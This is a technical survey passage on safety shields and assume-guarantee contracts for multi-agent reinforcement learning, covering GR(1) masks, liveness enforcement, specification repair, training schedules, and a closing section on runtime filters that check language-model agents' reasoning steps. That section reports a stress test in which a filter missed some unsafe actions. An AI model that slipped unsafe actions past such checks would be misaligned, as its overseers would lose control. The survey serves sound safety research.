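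Exploration that fades gradually may not be enough either. Suppose robot 2 is on the bridge at step 1 and the exploration rate at step t is εₜ:

- With εₜ = 1/t, robot 2 leaves with probability 1, but its expected waiting time is infinite.
- With εₜ = 1/t², it stays forever with a probability of about 36%.

The difference is that the leaving probabilities add up to infinity for 1/t and to a finite number for 1/t².

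Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) say in *Follow the STARs* that if every state in a region can be reached from every other, a policy that gives every action a positive probability will visit every state infinitely often with probability 1, and so needs no shield to keep reaching its goal. They add that these visits are extremely rare in practice. Their statement also needs a lower bound on the probabilities, since the policy with εₜ = 1/t² gives every action a positive probability and may still stay on the bridge forever.

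Exploration therefore meets a justice condition with probability 1 if the model is finite and two further conditions hold:

- From every state the team can reach, the agent has a sequence of permitted actions that leads to a state where the condition holds, whatever the other agents do.
- Each action in that sequence keeps a probability above some fixed positive bound for as long as the system runs.

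Deployed policies usually violate the bound, because developers remove the exploration. A different test applies to policies that no longer change. If these policies have finite memory, they turn a finite model into a Markov chain. The chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The justice condition holds with probability 1 exactly when every such set that the chain can reach contains a state that satisfies the condition. Robot 2's final policy fails this test, because the chain can settle in the single state R₂. A designer would have to repeat the test whenever any agent's policy changes.

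Passing the test still gives a weaker guarantee than the GR(1) specification assumes. If GF ¬b holds with probability 1, robot 1's crossing goal also holds only with probability 1, not on every run, and its wait has no guaranteed bound. The deadline recommended earlier, G(b → X ¬b), avoids both problems.

### The winning region as an action mask

The GR(1) algorithm produces a controller, which leaves a learning agent little to decide. Georgescu and colleagues keep only the winning region W and build a mask from it, much as in a safety game. In state ν, after the environment's move x′, the mask contains every system move y′ that obeys the transition rule ρₛ and leads back into W:

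mask(ν, x′) = { y′ : (ν, x′, y′) satisfies ρₛ and (x′, y′) ∈ W }

Their printed formula leaves out the condition that the next state lies in W, but their explanation and propositions require it. They prove that the play stays in W and the mask is never empty as long as the environment satisfies its assumptions.

This mask blocks more than a safety mask. Suppose the bridge has a ditch beside it that robot 1 can't get out of. Driving into the ditch causes no collision, so a safety mask permits it. But robot 1 could never cross the bridge again, so the ditch is outside the GR(1) winning region and the GR(1) mask blocks the move.

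The shield does not make robot 1 cross. With the assumption GF ¬b, all three safe states of the bridge are winning. When the bridge is empty and robot 2 stays off, robot 1's mask contains "stay" and "drive on". When robot 1 is on the bridge, the mask contains "stay" and "drive off". Robot 1 can therefore wait at an empty bridge forever, like the valve that stays shut. Georgescu and colleagues state that their shield keeps liveness achievable but does not enforce it.

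For a single agent, the result is an unmet goal, but in a contract it can also break an assumption that another agent relies on. Each robot promised to be off the bridge infinitely often, and these promises were sound for controllers that meet their goals. Robot 1's mask lets it park on the bridge forever, which breaks robot 2's assumption GF ¬a. Two learners can therefore both obey their GR(1) masks while one parks and the other waits.

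### Shields that enforce liveness

Anand and colleagues enforce liveness by changing how likely each action is, as well as by removing actions. Their shield works on a finished policy that assigns a probability μ(a) to each action a. It uses a template with the kinds of restriction described earlier for assumptions, here applied to the agent's own actions: forbidden actions, actions to take only finitely often, and live groups. In each state, the shield replaces μ(a) as follows:

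- A forbidden action gets 0.
- An action that the agent may take only finitely often gets μ(a) − γ·c, where c counts how often the agent has taken it there.
- An action in a live group gets μ(a) + γ·c, where c counts the visits to the group's states since the agent last took one of the group's actions.

The shield then sets negative values to 0 and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. Finally, it removes any action whose probability is at most a threshold θ and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the pressure grows, and an operator can change it while the agent runs.

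Take a robot 2 that stays on the bridge with probability 0.98 per step and leaves with probability 0.02. Let its live group contain "drive off", and set γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01. After c wasted steps on the bridge, it leaves with probability (0.02 + 0.1c)/(1 + 0.1c):

| Wasted steps c | Probability of driving off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 970 | 100% |

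With the shield, robot 2 wastes about 4 steps per stay on average, compared with 49 without it. At c = 970 the probability of staying falls to the threshold and the shield removes that action. The threshold therefore gives the justice condition a hard deadline, though robot 2 will almost never reach it.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy follows its template, so runs that start in the winning region meet the goal. This holds for every such run if the designer treats chance as an adversary when computing the template, and with probability 1 if the designer keeps chance random. They also prove that small enough γ and θ keep the reward within any chosen margin of the original policy's. For discounted rewards, this requires every state to be winning. For long-run average rewards, the agent must also be able to reach every state from every other, and the basic theorem covers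 only goals of the form "visit this set infinitely often".

The researchers tested how γ affects liveness and reward on 383 generated grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. They trained a robot to collect reward and used the shield to make it keep visiting a separate target region. Over 100,000 steps per grid, the shielded robot visited the target far more often than a robot that took extra random actions and earned a similar reward. Raising γ increased the visits but lowered the reward, most steeply where the target was far from the rewards. The researchers could not obtain the closest competing tools, so they compared the shield only with random actions. In a second test, the shield made a simulated lunar lander touch down on its pad, but they report no success rates.

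The shield needs the transition graph but no probabilities or rewards. The time to compute the template grows roughly as nᵈ for n states and d priority levels in the goal. The method acts after training, so the agent does not learn to work with it.

All of these tests involve one agent, but templates would repair the broken contract in the bridge example. Each robot's shield can make it drive off the bridge again and again without help, so both justice assumptions hold. Each robot then finds the bridge free infinitely often, and a live group containing "drive on" makes the robot cross.

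### When the propositions are wrong

The discussion so far assumes that a and b are correct. A learning agent receives camera images or sensor readings, and a labelling function turns them into propositions. If robot 1's camera misses robot 2, the shield applies the mask for the wrong state. If the camera detects a robot that isn't there, a monitor may record a breach that never happened. Two agents' labelling functions can also give the same proposition different values. Adalat and colleagues check during certification that propositions shared by several agents get the same value for all of them. This is easy in a simulator but harder with separate cameras.

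One remedy is to let perception return several candidate states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses labelled observations held back from training to calibrate the perception system, which then returns a set of states that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. The shield acts on the whole set. If robot 1's set contains both "bridge empty" and "robot 2 on the bridge", a shield that permits only actions that are safe in every listed state makes robot 1 wait.

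*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also uses the agent's history of actions and observations. It starts from a shield designed for perfect perception and considers every probability distribution over states that fits this history. It permits an action only if, under each of those distributions, the original shield would allow the action with at least a chosen probability.

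Both methods give only probabilistic guarantees, whereas a contract of the kind described earlier requires every possible run to keep the promise. Learning also makes calibration harder, because a new policy visits new states that the calibration data may not represent. The conformal method therefore simulates the shielded agent, collects more data, and calibrates again.

### Repairing a specification after a breach

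Suppose the propositions are right and an assumption really is false. The original mask is then of little use, since the designer computed it for a world that does not exist. Georgescu and colleagues respond by changing the specification while the agent is in operation:

1. **Monitor.** A program checks every step against the assumptions.
2. **Pause.** When a step violates one, the agent stops its normal operation.
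3. **Weaken the assumptions.** A learner called ILASP takes the run up to the violation as an example that the new assumptions must allow. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples.
4. **Test.** The synthesis tool Spectra checks whether the old guarantees are still realizable under the weaker assumptions. If they are, it computes a new winning region and the agent continues with a new mask.
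5. **Weaken the guarantees only if necessary.** If the test fails, Spectra returns a counter-strategy. The learner uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the two tools repeat the exchange until the specification is realizable.

By the soundness theorem, if a specification with assumptions A and guarantees G is realizable and a run violates A, the repair returns a realizable specification with assumptions A′ and guarantees G′. The observed run satisfies A′, every run that satisfied A also satisfies A′, and every run that satisfied G also satisfies G′. In the proof, these properties come largely from the earlier repair procedure by Buckworth and colleagues, on which the method builds. Replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" would also satisfy the theorem, so it ensures that the specification is consistent, but not that the remaining guarantees are useful.

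Only violations of initial conditions and transition rules can trigger a repair. For justice conditions, the monitor can only warn that a condition has not held for a long time.

### Methane and high water together

A pump must keep a mine from flooding but must not run near methane, which could explode. With h for high water, m for methane and p for "the pump is on", the Minepump specification contains:

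- Guarantee 1: G(h → X p)
- Guarantee 2: G(m → X ¬p)
- Assumption 1: after two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- Assumption 2: G(¬h ∨ ¬m), so high water and methane never occur together.

When they do occur together, guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on in the next step and guarantee 2 requires it to be off. The learner removes assumption 2, and Spectra reports that the guarantees are now unrealizable, because the environment can raise both signals at once. One guarantee has to give way. Logic doesn't determine which, but pumping after methane is the more dangerous error, so the repair weakens guarantee 1 to

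G((h ∧ ¬m) → X p)

| High water | Methane | Original mask | Repaired mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | on, off | on, off |
| yes | no | on | on |
| no | yes | off | off |
| yes | yes | empty | off |

The change affects only the row in which the original shield had nothing to offer.

Georgescu and colleagues also add the goal that high water always clears eventually. This goal is unrealizable at first because methane might never go away, so they assume GF(¬m ∧ X ¬m), which provides two methane-free steps in a row infinitely often. In their simulation, two such steps are enough to bring the water from its maximum of 18 units down to 10, the threshold for high water, even with the heaviest inflow of 2 per step, because the pump removes 6 per step. The assumption holds there with probability 1 because methane follows a fixed random process, with a 25% chance of clearing at each step. That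 chance would not be fixed if a learning teammate controlled a ventilation fan.

The agents trained in a simulated mine where assumption 2 held and were then tested where it did not. They learned with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Success means meeting both guarantee 2 and the repaired guarantee 1. Rewards are negative because they consist of penalties.

| Controller in the test | Success | Reward | Actions overridden |
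|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 | – |
| DQN without a shield | 0% | −672 | – |
| DQN with the original shield | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| DQN with adaptive repair | 100% | −765 | 19% |

The original shield in this table allows any action the agent chooses when the shield's mask is empty. That agent spent 99% of its time in the winning region, yet no test run succeeded, because one wrong step in the remaining 1% is enough to fail. Adaptive repair reduced the reward only slightly, since the last two rewards differ by 18, about one and a half times the standard error of that difference. The agent with adaptive repair earned a far higher reward than the fixed controller for the repaired specification, because a mask leaves the agent free to pump when electricity is cheap. The table has no DQN agent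 with a shield repaired in advance, so it doesn't show the effect of discovering the problem during operation.

### A submarine that runs out of air faster

The second test, the Atari game Seaquest, includes that comparison. A submarine must rescue divers at four depths and surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test environment it uses two per step once its oxygen has fallen to 48 of 64 units.

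The repair dropped the assumption that the faster rate never starts at that point. The guarantees were then unrealizable, so it also dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two greatest depths, 68 and 92. This fits the submarine's range at the faster rate. The submarine moves 4 depth units per step and a full tank lasts 32 steps, which is enough for a return trip to depth 44 (22 steps) but not to depth 68 (34 steps).

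The agent with adaptive repair never ran out of oxygen in the test and earned an average reward of 58.8. An agent whose shield already contained the repair earned 75.6, but with five training runs each, this difference is smaller than its standard error. With the original shield, the agent failed every time and earned nothing. Two methods that train agents to respect constraints without blocking their actions also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but earned only about 20. Success here means only that the oxygen guarantee held, since no shield in the test enforced the rescues.

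### Between the breach and the new mask

Georgescu and colleagues pause the agent during the repair. They don't report how long repairs take or describe a controller for the pause, though they acknowledge that the exchange between the learner and the synthesis tool can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. An Atari emulator can be paused along with the agent, but water keeps flowing into a mine. If the pump stays off, water at the threshold of 10 units can reach the maximum of 18 in four steps.

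Seaquest leaves even less time. A submarine at depth 92 needs 23 steps to surface. With 48 units of oxygen and the faster rate, it arrives with 2 units left. If it waited one step, it would arrive with none and break the guarantee.

The repair also came in time only because of where the designers put the change. If the faster rate had started at 40 units, a submarine at depth 92 would have been lost whatever its new mask permitted. The original shield would have allowed it to be there, since 40 units are plenty at the normal rate. Georgescu and colleagues state as a corollary that the new winning region always contains the current state, but their proof covers runs of the new shield. It does not show that the old shield left the agent in a state from which the new one can win. Realizability does not guarantee this either, because it only requires that the system can win from the initial states,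 and the submarine is no longer in one.

Something else therefore has to protect the system in the meantime. A designer could separate the assumptions that are certain from those that may turn out to be false. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) does this by marking some assumptions as hard and allowing repair to change only the others. Solving a second safety game in advance, with the hard assumptions alone, would give a fallback controller and the states from which it works. The normal shield would have to keep the agent inside those states, which restricts the agent even in normal operation. For foreseeable failures, the designer can also prepare repaired shields in advance, so that switching takes no time.

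### When another agent relied on the weakened guarantee

Suppose a robotic cart carries ore through the mine's lowest tunnel, and its shield assumes guarantee 1, that the pump runs after every step with high water. After the repair, the pump stays off when there is both high water and methane. The pump's shield is correct for its new specification, but the cart's mask still lets it drive into a tunnel that may be filling with water.

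The repaired contract refines the original one, but refinement as defined earlier does not protect the cart. Under the old assumption, high water and methane never coincide, so "high water without methane" means the same as "high water", and the pump still meets its original guarantee. But that guarantee applied only while the assumption held, and the assumption has just failed. In Seaquest the repaired contract does not refine the original, because the submarine would no longer have to rescue the deepest divers even if the oxygen rate went back to normal.

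The cart's monitor would detect the first step in which the water is high and the pump fails to start. The cart could then repair its specification, and might weaken a guarantee on which a third agent relies. Under an acyclic contract, repairs pass only from an agent to those that rely on its guarantees and can stop at the last agent, but under a circular contract they can return to the pump. If each agent chooses from a finite list of formulas, the repairs must end because each one makes some assumption strictly weaker, but the agents may then no longer guarantee anything to each other.

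Repairing the whole contract is safer. Under the certification of Adalat and colleagues, the designer must repeat both tests, because the weaker obligations may no longer entail the team's specification and the joint game must now include behaviour that the old model excluded. That behaviour can shrink the game's winning region, even though weaker obligations alone would enlarge it. All agents must then receive masks from the new game at the same time.

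Their theorem covers contract changes only between episodes, when the team restarts from a certified state. To switch contracts mid-run, a designer would have to replay the history through the new monitors and check that the resulting state lies in the new winning region. Georgescu and colleagues tested only single agents and describe multi-agent systems as a longer-term goal.

Since a weakened guarantee can affect the whole team, a repair should weaken as few as possible. The procedure of Buckworth and colleagues stops at the first repair that works, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) shows that it can give up guarantees needlessly. In the paper's example, an arbiter shares a bus between two components and may grant access only while the bus is active. The specification assumes that the bus is always active, but the bus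 then switches off. The older procedure drops both the assumption and the rule against granting access to an inactive bus. Weakening the assumption to say that the bus is active infinitely often would have been enough, and would have kept every guarantee. The paper's own method found repairs that keep every guarantee in all five of its case studies.

That repair creates a problem for a team of learning agents. If another agent controls the bus, that agent's mask can enforce "always active", and a monitor can detect the first breach. A mask cannot enforce the justice condition "active infinitely often", and a monitor cannot detect a breach of it.

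## Training agents under contracts

A contract made up of safety obligations holds throughout training, because each mask enforces its agent's obligation from the first episode. But each agent's environment is non-stationary, because it includes teammates whose behavior changes as they learn, so the same action begins to lead to different results. An agent can spend thousands of episodes adapting to behavior that its teammates no longer show.

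A contract confines this drift to the actions inside the masks. In the 0/1 example, if agent 2 promises always to pick 0, its behaviour can't change, and agent 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Most promises are much less restrictive. In the car platoon, a car following another at 10 m/s can take any of its three actions at gaps between 43 and 177 metres, so it can keep its promise even if its usual gap shifts from 170 metres to 50. A contract makes a teammate's behaviour stationary only in states where the mask contains a single action.

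### Training one agent at a time

Brorholt and colleagues remove the remaining drift by training the agents one after another, which they call cascading learning. In their definition, agent i depends on agent j if a change in agent j's policy can change the probability of anything agent i observes. The algorithm draws a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent it depends on, and then repeats these steps:

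1. Pick an agent with no outgoing arrows. If there is none, the graph contains a cycle and the algorithm stops with an error.
2. Train this agent. Agents that have already been through this step follow their finished policies, and the others choose permitted actions at random.
3. Freeze the new policy and delete the agent from the graph.

The agents acting at random can't disturb the training, because the learning agent doesn't depend on them. Brorholt and colleagues prove that each agent's observations have exactly the same distribution in training as in the finished team.

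The contract makes this order possible by removing dependencies. In the chemical plant, downstream units affect the volume in a unit's tank by drawing liquid. Upstream units would also affect it if they could run empty, which would create cycles in the dependency graph. Their shields keep them from running empty, so each unit depends only on the units downstream, and training can proceed from unit 10 back to unit 1.

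This is the reverse of the order for building the shields, which ran from unit 1 to unit 10. Designers also build the platoon's shields from back to front but have to train its cars from front to back. A car's shield allows for anything the car ahead might do, but its policy can earn a good reward only if it fits how the car ahead actually drives.

Each agent minimizes its own cost, so the resulting policies may not be the best for the team. Brorholt and colleagues prove that they are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can help one agent without harming another, if training finds each agent's optimal policy and that policy is unique. In any other set of policies, the first agent in the training order whose policy differs must have a higher cost, because everything it depends on is unchanged and its optimal policy is unique.

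Uniqueness matters because an agent with several equally good options may choose one that harms others. Suppose unit 9 can draw liquid for free from either of two units, but one of them would then have to buy expensive replacements. Training may settle on drawing from that unit, although switching to the other would spare it the expense and leave unit 9 no worse off. Pareto optimality is also a weak property. The theorem allows an outcome in which the second car in the platoon could drive a little more smoothly, slightly raising its own cost but lowering the costs of all the cars behind it.

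### Costs in the platoon and the plant

In the platoon experiment, an agent's cost is the sum of the gaps it observes in front of its car over 100 seconds. In the plant, the cost is the money spent on outside suppliers. Brorholt and colleagues compared cascading learning with a central learner that used the same shields and chose one joint action for the team. They also trained agents without shields using MAPPO, an algorithm in which the agents act separately but learn from a shared estimate of how well the team is doing. They ran every experiment ten times and averaged costs over 1,000 episodes.

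| Method | Ten-car platoon | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded agents acting at random | 71,871 | – |
| Shielded central learner | only slightly better than random | 292 |
| Shielded cascading learning, best result | 26,435 | 172 |
| Unshielded MAPPO, best result | 16,854 | 291 |

The comparison with the central learner is the least confounded, because the shields and the learning method were the same. For nine controlled cars, the central learner chooses among 3⁹ = 19,683 joint accelerations, while each cascading learner chooses among three. The central policy did not improve with more training.

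Dividing the platoon costs by nine cars and 100 seconds gives average gaps of about 80 metres for random driving, 29 metres for cascading learning, and at most 19 metres for the best MAPPO policy. When Brorholt and colleagues inspected that policy, they found that the cars drove very close together despite the risk of a crash. MAPPO's results also varied widely. Many runs still had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mostly because of the penalty for unsafe states. The researchers chose this penalty, 1,600 per step, by doubling it from 100 until safety began to worsen.

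The difference between 19 and 29 metres arises partly because the shield must plan for the worst case. At 10 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, it forbids coasting in case the car ahead brakes ten times in a row. The front car's acceleration is random, with probabilities that depend on its speed. From 10 m/s, the probability of ten consecutive braking steps is (1/3)⁶ × (1/4)⁴, or about 1 in 187,000, which a learner that only minimizes average cost can ignore.

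These figures are baselines from 2024. Brorholt and colleagues ran MAPPO with its default settings and did not train it with the shields, so the comparison does not separate the effect of shielding from the effect of the learning algorithm.

### Letting the reward choose the contract

Cascading learning does not work when the dependencies are circular, so Adalat and colleagues train all the agents at once and use the reward to choose among contracts they have already certified.

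The contract with the largest masks does not always lead to the highest reward. Suppose two robots meet in a wide corridor and each can keep left or right. Every combination is safe, but the robots pass each other only if both keep left or both keep right. If the masks allow both actions, random exploration succeeds half the time. If the contract requires both robots to keep left, each mask allows only one action, and the robots always pass.

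Adalat and colleagues choose contracts with a multi-armed bandit, a method for dividing trials among options with unknown payoffs. Training proceeds in blocks of five or ten episodes, each under one contract. After each block, the selector records the average return, then multiplies the weight of all older results by 0.95. It first tries every contract once. After that it picks the contract with the highest value of

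average return + β √(log(1 + N) / N_C)

Here N_C is the total weight of the results for contract C, and N is the sum of these weights over all contracts, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. The second term is a bonus for contracts with few recent trials, and β sets its size. The selector needs this bonus because the payoffs change as the agents learn, so a contract that did badly early in training may do well later.

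With a discount of 0.95, N approaches 20. Suppose there are two contracts, β is 1, and contract A earns 5 more per block than contract B. A's bonus settles at about 0.4, while B's grows by 2.6% with each block in which B isn't tried. The selector returns to B about once every 46 blocks, which is reasonable.

This rule would work poorly with a large library. A contract that the selector has tried once has a bonus of about 3,800 after 300 blocks without another trial, which is far more than any train can earn in an episode. If all 337 contracts certified for Flatland were separate options, the selector would therefore spend nearly all of its time cycling through them. The real selector may have had far fewer options. Adalat and colleagues describe the library for Level-Based Foraging as small, although they certified 390 contracts there.

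In that benchmark they set β to 0 to avoid repeated trials of poor contracts. But without a bonus, a contract that had its only trial while the agents were still incompetent may never get another. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because it reduces a contract's total return and its weight by the same factor, so its average stays the same until the next trial.

### Why safety is proved and convergence is not

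The safety of this procedure does not depend on the selector's choices. Every contract in the library is certified, every episode starts in a state that the certificate covers, and one contract governs the whole episode. The soundness theorem therefore applies to each episode.

Switching contracts mid-episode would invalidate this argument even in the 0/1 example, where the masks never depend on the past. Suppose the team replaces "agent 2 always picks 0" with "agent 1 always picks 0". If agent 2 changes its mask one step before agent 1, both may pick 1. The agents must therefore agree on the active contract at the end of a block, when they may also exchange their returns. They need no such communication during an episode.

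Adalat and colleagues also prove that if some contract in the library permits an optimal safe policy, then the best policy available under the library is as good as the best safe policy overall. For example, a contract meets this condition if its masks contain only the optimal action in every state that the team can reach. Writing that contract requires already knowing an optimal policy, so the theorem doesn't help designers choose formulas.

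It also does not show that the agents will find the policy. The selector evaluates each contract over a few episodes, using agents that have trained mostly under other contracts and are still changing. Adalat and colleagues state that they have no convergence guarantee for the selector.

### Rewards on six benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithms on six benchmarks, with three runs of one million steps per setting. Eight algorithms had no shield, including three that tried to satisfy the safety constraint through costs during learning. Five had ordinary shields. The other two, Contract-IPPO and Contract-IQL, combined contract shields with standard methods in which each agent learns independently. The researchers used Shielded-Joint-PPO, a central learner with a shield, as an upper benchmark for reward.

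Wherever ordinary local shields existed, the contract learners earned more than learners with those shields, and their reward curves approached that of the central learner. This comparison covers three benchmarks: Flatland, Level-Based Foraging and the car platoon. In the other three, the chosen specifications admitted no ordinary local shields:

- In RWARE, Adalat and colleagues left out every shielded learner except the contract learners and the central one.
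- In Connector, an agent has a reserved route but no action that can force a teammate off it. They left out the same learners here.
- In Pressure Plate, the ordinary shielded learners had to keep the runner out of the doorways, so beating them shows only that the task requires the holders' cooperation.

The results are better evidence for the masks than for the selector. Because so few certified contracts were stricter than the team's specification, the selector had no real choice in Pressure Plate or RWARE. It could choose among at most three different sets of masks in Flatland and two in each of the other benchmarks. Adalat and colleagues report rewards as learning curves from only three runs per setting, so small differences between curves mean little.

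### Contracts that agents are paid to keep

A designer can also turn a contract into a reward and leave the agents free to break it. Unlike a shield, this does not guarantee that the agents comply, but the contract can include promises that no mask can enforce, such as reaching a goal.

In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2024) write each component's assumptions and guarantees as regular languages, which finite automata can recognize, and translate them automatically into rewards. Each component then learns by playing a game against its neighbours, whose behaviour the assumptions describe. The approach gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its specification.

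*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023 preprint) derives a lower bound on the probability that a team of two components succeeds, meaning that both automata are in accepting states at the same step. Calculating this probability exactly requires a value for every combination of both components' states and both automata's states. Instead, each component calculates a local value from its own state and the states of both automata, and the product of the two local values is the lower bound. If each component has 1,000 states and each automaton has 5, the exact calculation covers 25 million combinations and each local one covers 25,000.

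The bound is the product of the local probabilities, so it shrinks as components are added. Two local probabilities of 0.95 give a bound of about 0.90. If the same multiplication extends to larger teams, ten components at 0.99 each also give about 0.90. That may be acceptable for completing deliveries, but it is too low for avoiding collisions. Each controller also reads the state of its neighbour's automaton, so it needs communication or some other way to track its neighbour's progress.

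*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies contracts to teams whose members have different abilities. In the main example, three robots move through a maze, one with the moves of a chess king, one with a knight's and one with a rook's. They must stand on pressure plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Each contract names one or more events, such as "the yellow plate goes down for the second time", and sets a time limit and a required probability of success for each. It also specifies which event comes next and contains an automaton that tracks whether each event may still be needed, is due now, or is no longer needed.

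In each round of training, an optimizer assigns an agent to each event in the plan and sets the required probabilities so that the team can reach its target with as little further training as possible. The agents furthest below their required probabilities then train, and the algorithm measures their success rates again. In the maze, the king at first succeeded in only 1% of trials on one plate, so the optimizer switched to another route and later gave several events to different robots. The estimated success rates for the six events in the final plan ranged from 98% to 100%, and their product is about 96%.

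Klukas and Neary deal with non-stationarity by letting the team work on only one event at a time. Agents not assigned to that event follow an idle policy, and the theory assumes that they don't interfere. The active agents therefore face teammates whose behaviour is fixed. However, agents can't work on separate events in parallel, which the researchers give as a likely reason for somewhat longer episodes in some environments.

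Under Klukas and Neary's composition theorem, if every event meets its required probability, so does every event in the combined contract, because the requirements apply to each event separately. Showing that an event meets its requirement is harder. The required probability must hold from the worst possible starting state, but the algorithm estimates an average from 128 test episodes with sampled starting states. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that these estimates are not certified lower bounds. Even if all 128 episodes succeed, Hoeffding's inequality, which they suggest using, shows with 95% confidence only that the average success rate is at least 89%. An exact binomial calculation raises that bound to 97.7%. The requirements in the maze were between 97% and 100%.

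On three other benchmarks, the trained teams completed all 50 final tests after each of five training runs. In a small timing trial, the competing methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. Klukas and Neary caution that the trial does not separate the effects of contracts and the learning algorithm, because their agents used simple tables and the others used neural networks.

In Four Buttons, one of these benchmarks, pressing the red button before the yellow one makes the task impossible to complete. A contract with a required success rate of 98% permits this mistake in up to 2% of attempts. A shield would enforce the correct order by blocking every move that could put an agent on the red button too early, including moves where the agent might slip sideways onto it.

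### Language-model agents

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *VACS*, extend assume-guarantee shields to language models that answer questions as a panel. Each action is a step of written reasoning, which the system converts into an operation, its arguments and a claim. A verifier checks the step against formal rules. If the step fails, the system generates alternatives, discards those that also fail, and uses the one closest in meaning and best supported by facts. If every alternative fails, the agent abstains.

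This filter is weaker than the shields described so far because it checks the current step but does not compute a winning region, so it may permit a step after which every continuation fails. It also depends on the conversion from text to formal claims, as a robot's shield depends on its camera.

The claim that the local filters make the whole panel consistent depends on three conditions. A_j is what agent j assumes about the messages it receives, and G_j is its guarantee that every step it takes obeys its rules and preserves a local invariant.

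| Condition | Meaning | How the paper says it is met | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1: A_j implies G_j for every agent | an agent that receives proper messages keeps its guarantee | local verification by the filter | the verifier checks rules at run time, but there is no proof that the invariant holds |
| O2: all G_j together imply all A_j | agents that keep their guarantees send proper messages | compatibility checks on a shared vocabulary | assumed; no proof and no reported check |
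| O3: all G_j together imply global consistency | if every agent keeps its guarantee, the panel does not contradict itself | induction over synchronized rounds | assumed; no written induction and only indirect tests |

As written, O1 and O2 have the flaw of the naive circular argument. Both are true if every assumption and guarantee is false, so they do not establish that any agent keeps its guarantee. Zhang and colleagues require the agents to proceed in lock-step rounds, which could supply the missing delay. An induction like Abadi and Lamport's would work if each assumption concerned only messages from earlier rounds, but the three conditions do not include this restriction.

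O2 is also doubtful because the agents do not all follow the same rules. The system infers how much weight each agent gives to completeness, conciseness, generality, soundness and safety, and gives the agent only the rules for values weighted above a threshold. Because the five weights add up to 1, a threshold of 0.4, which worked best in one test, leaves an agent with at most two of the five rules. An agent that weighs all five values equally gets none, so its teammates may rely on it not to contradict established facts although its filter never checks for that.

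The experiments provide some indirect evidence for O3. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the filters raised the rate of logical inconsistency from 0% to 14.7% but left accuracy at 95.0%. In a separate stress test, the system rejected or replaced unsafe actions in 96.8% of adversarial cases. A shield that worked as specified would do so in every case, and the paper does not explain the remaining 3.2%. The paper also reports a gain of 3.0 points over a shield-only baseline on a cybersecurity benchmark, but the scores it gives, 82.0% and 90.0%, differ by 8 points.

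The agents in these tests did not learn under their filters. Zhang and colleagues gave four models fixed roles, such as an emphasis on rigour or efficiency, and inferred the models' values once in advance. They acknowledge that a model's behaviour can drift with its prompt and history. Such drift could make the rules out of date, because the inferred values determine which promises each agent must keep.
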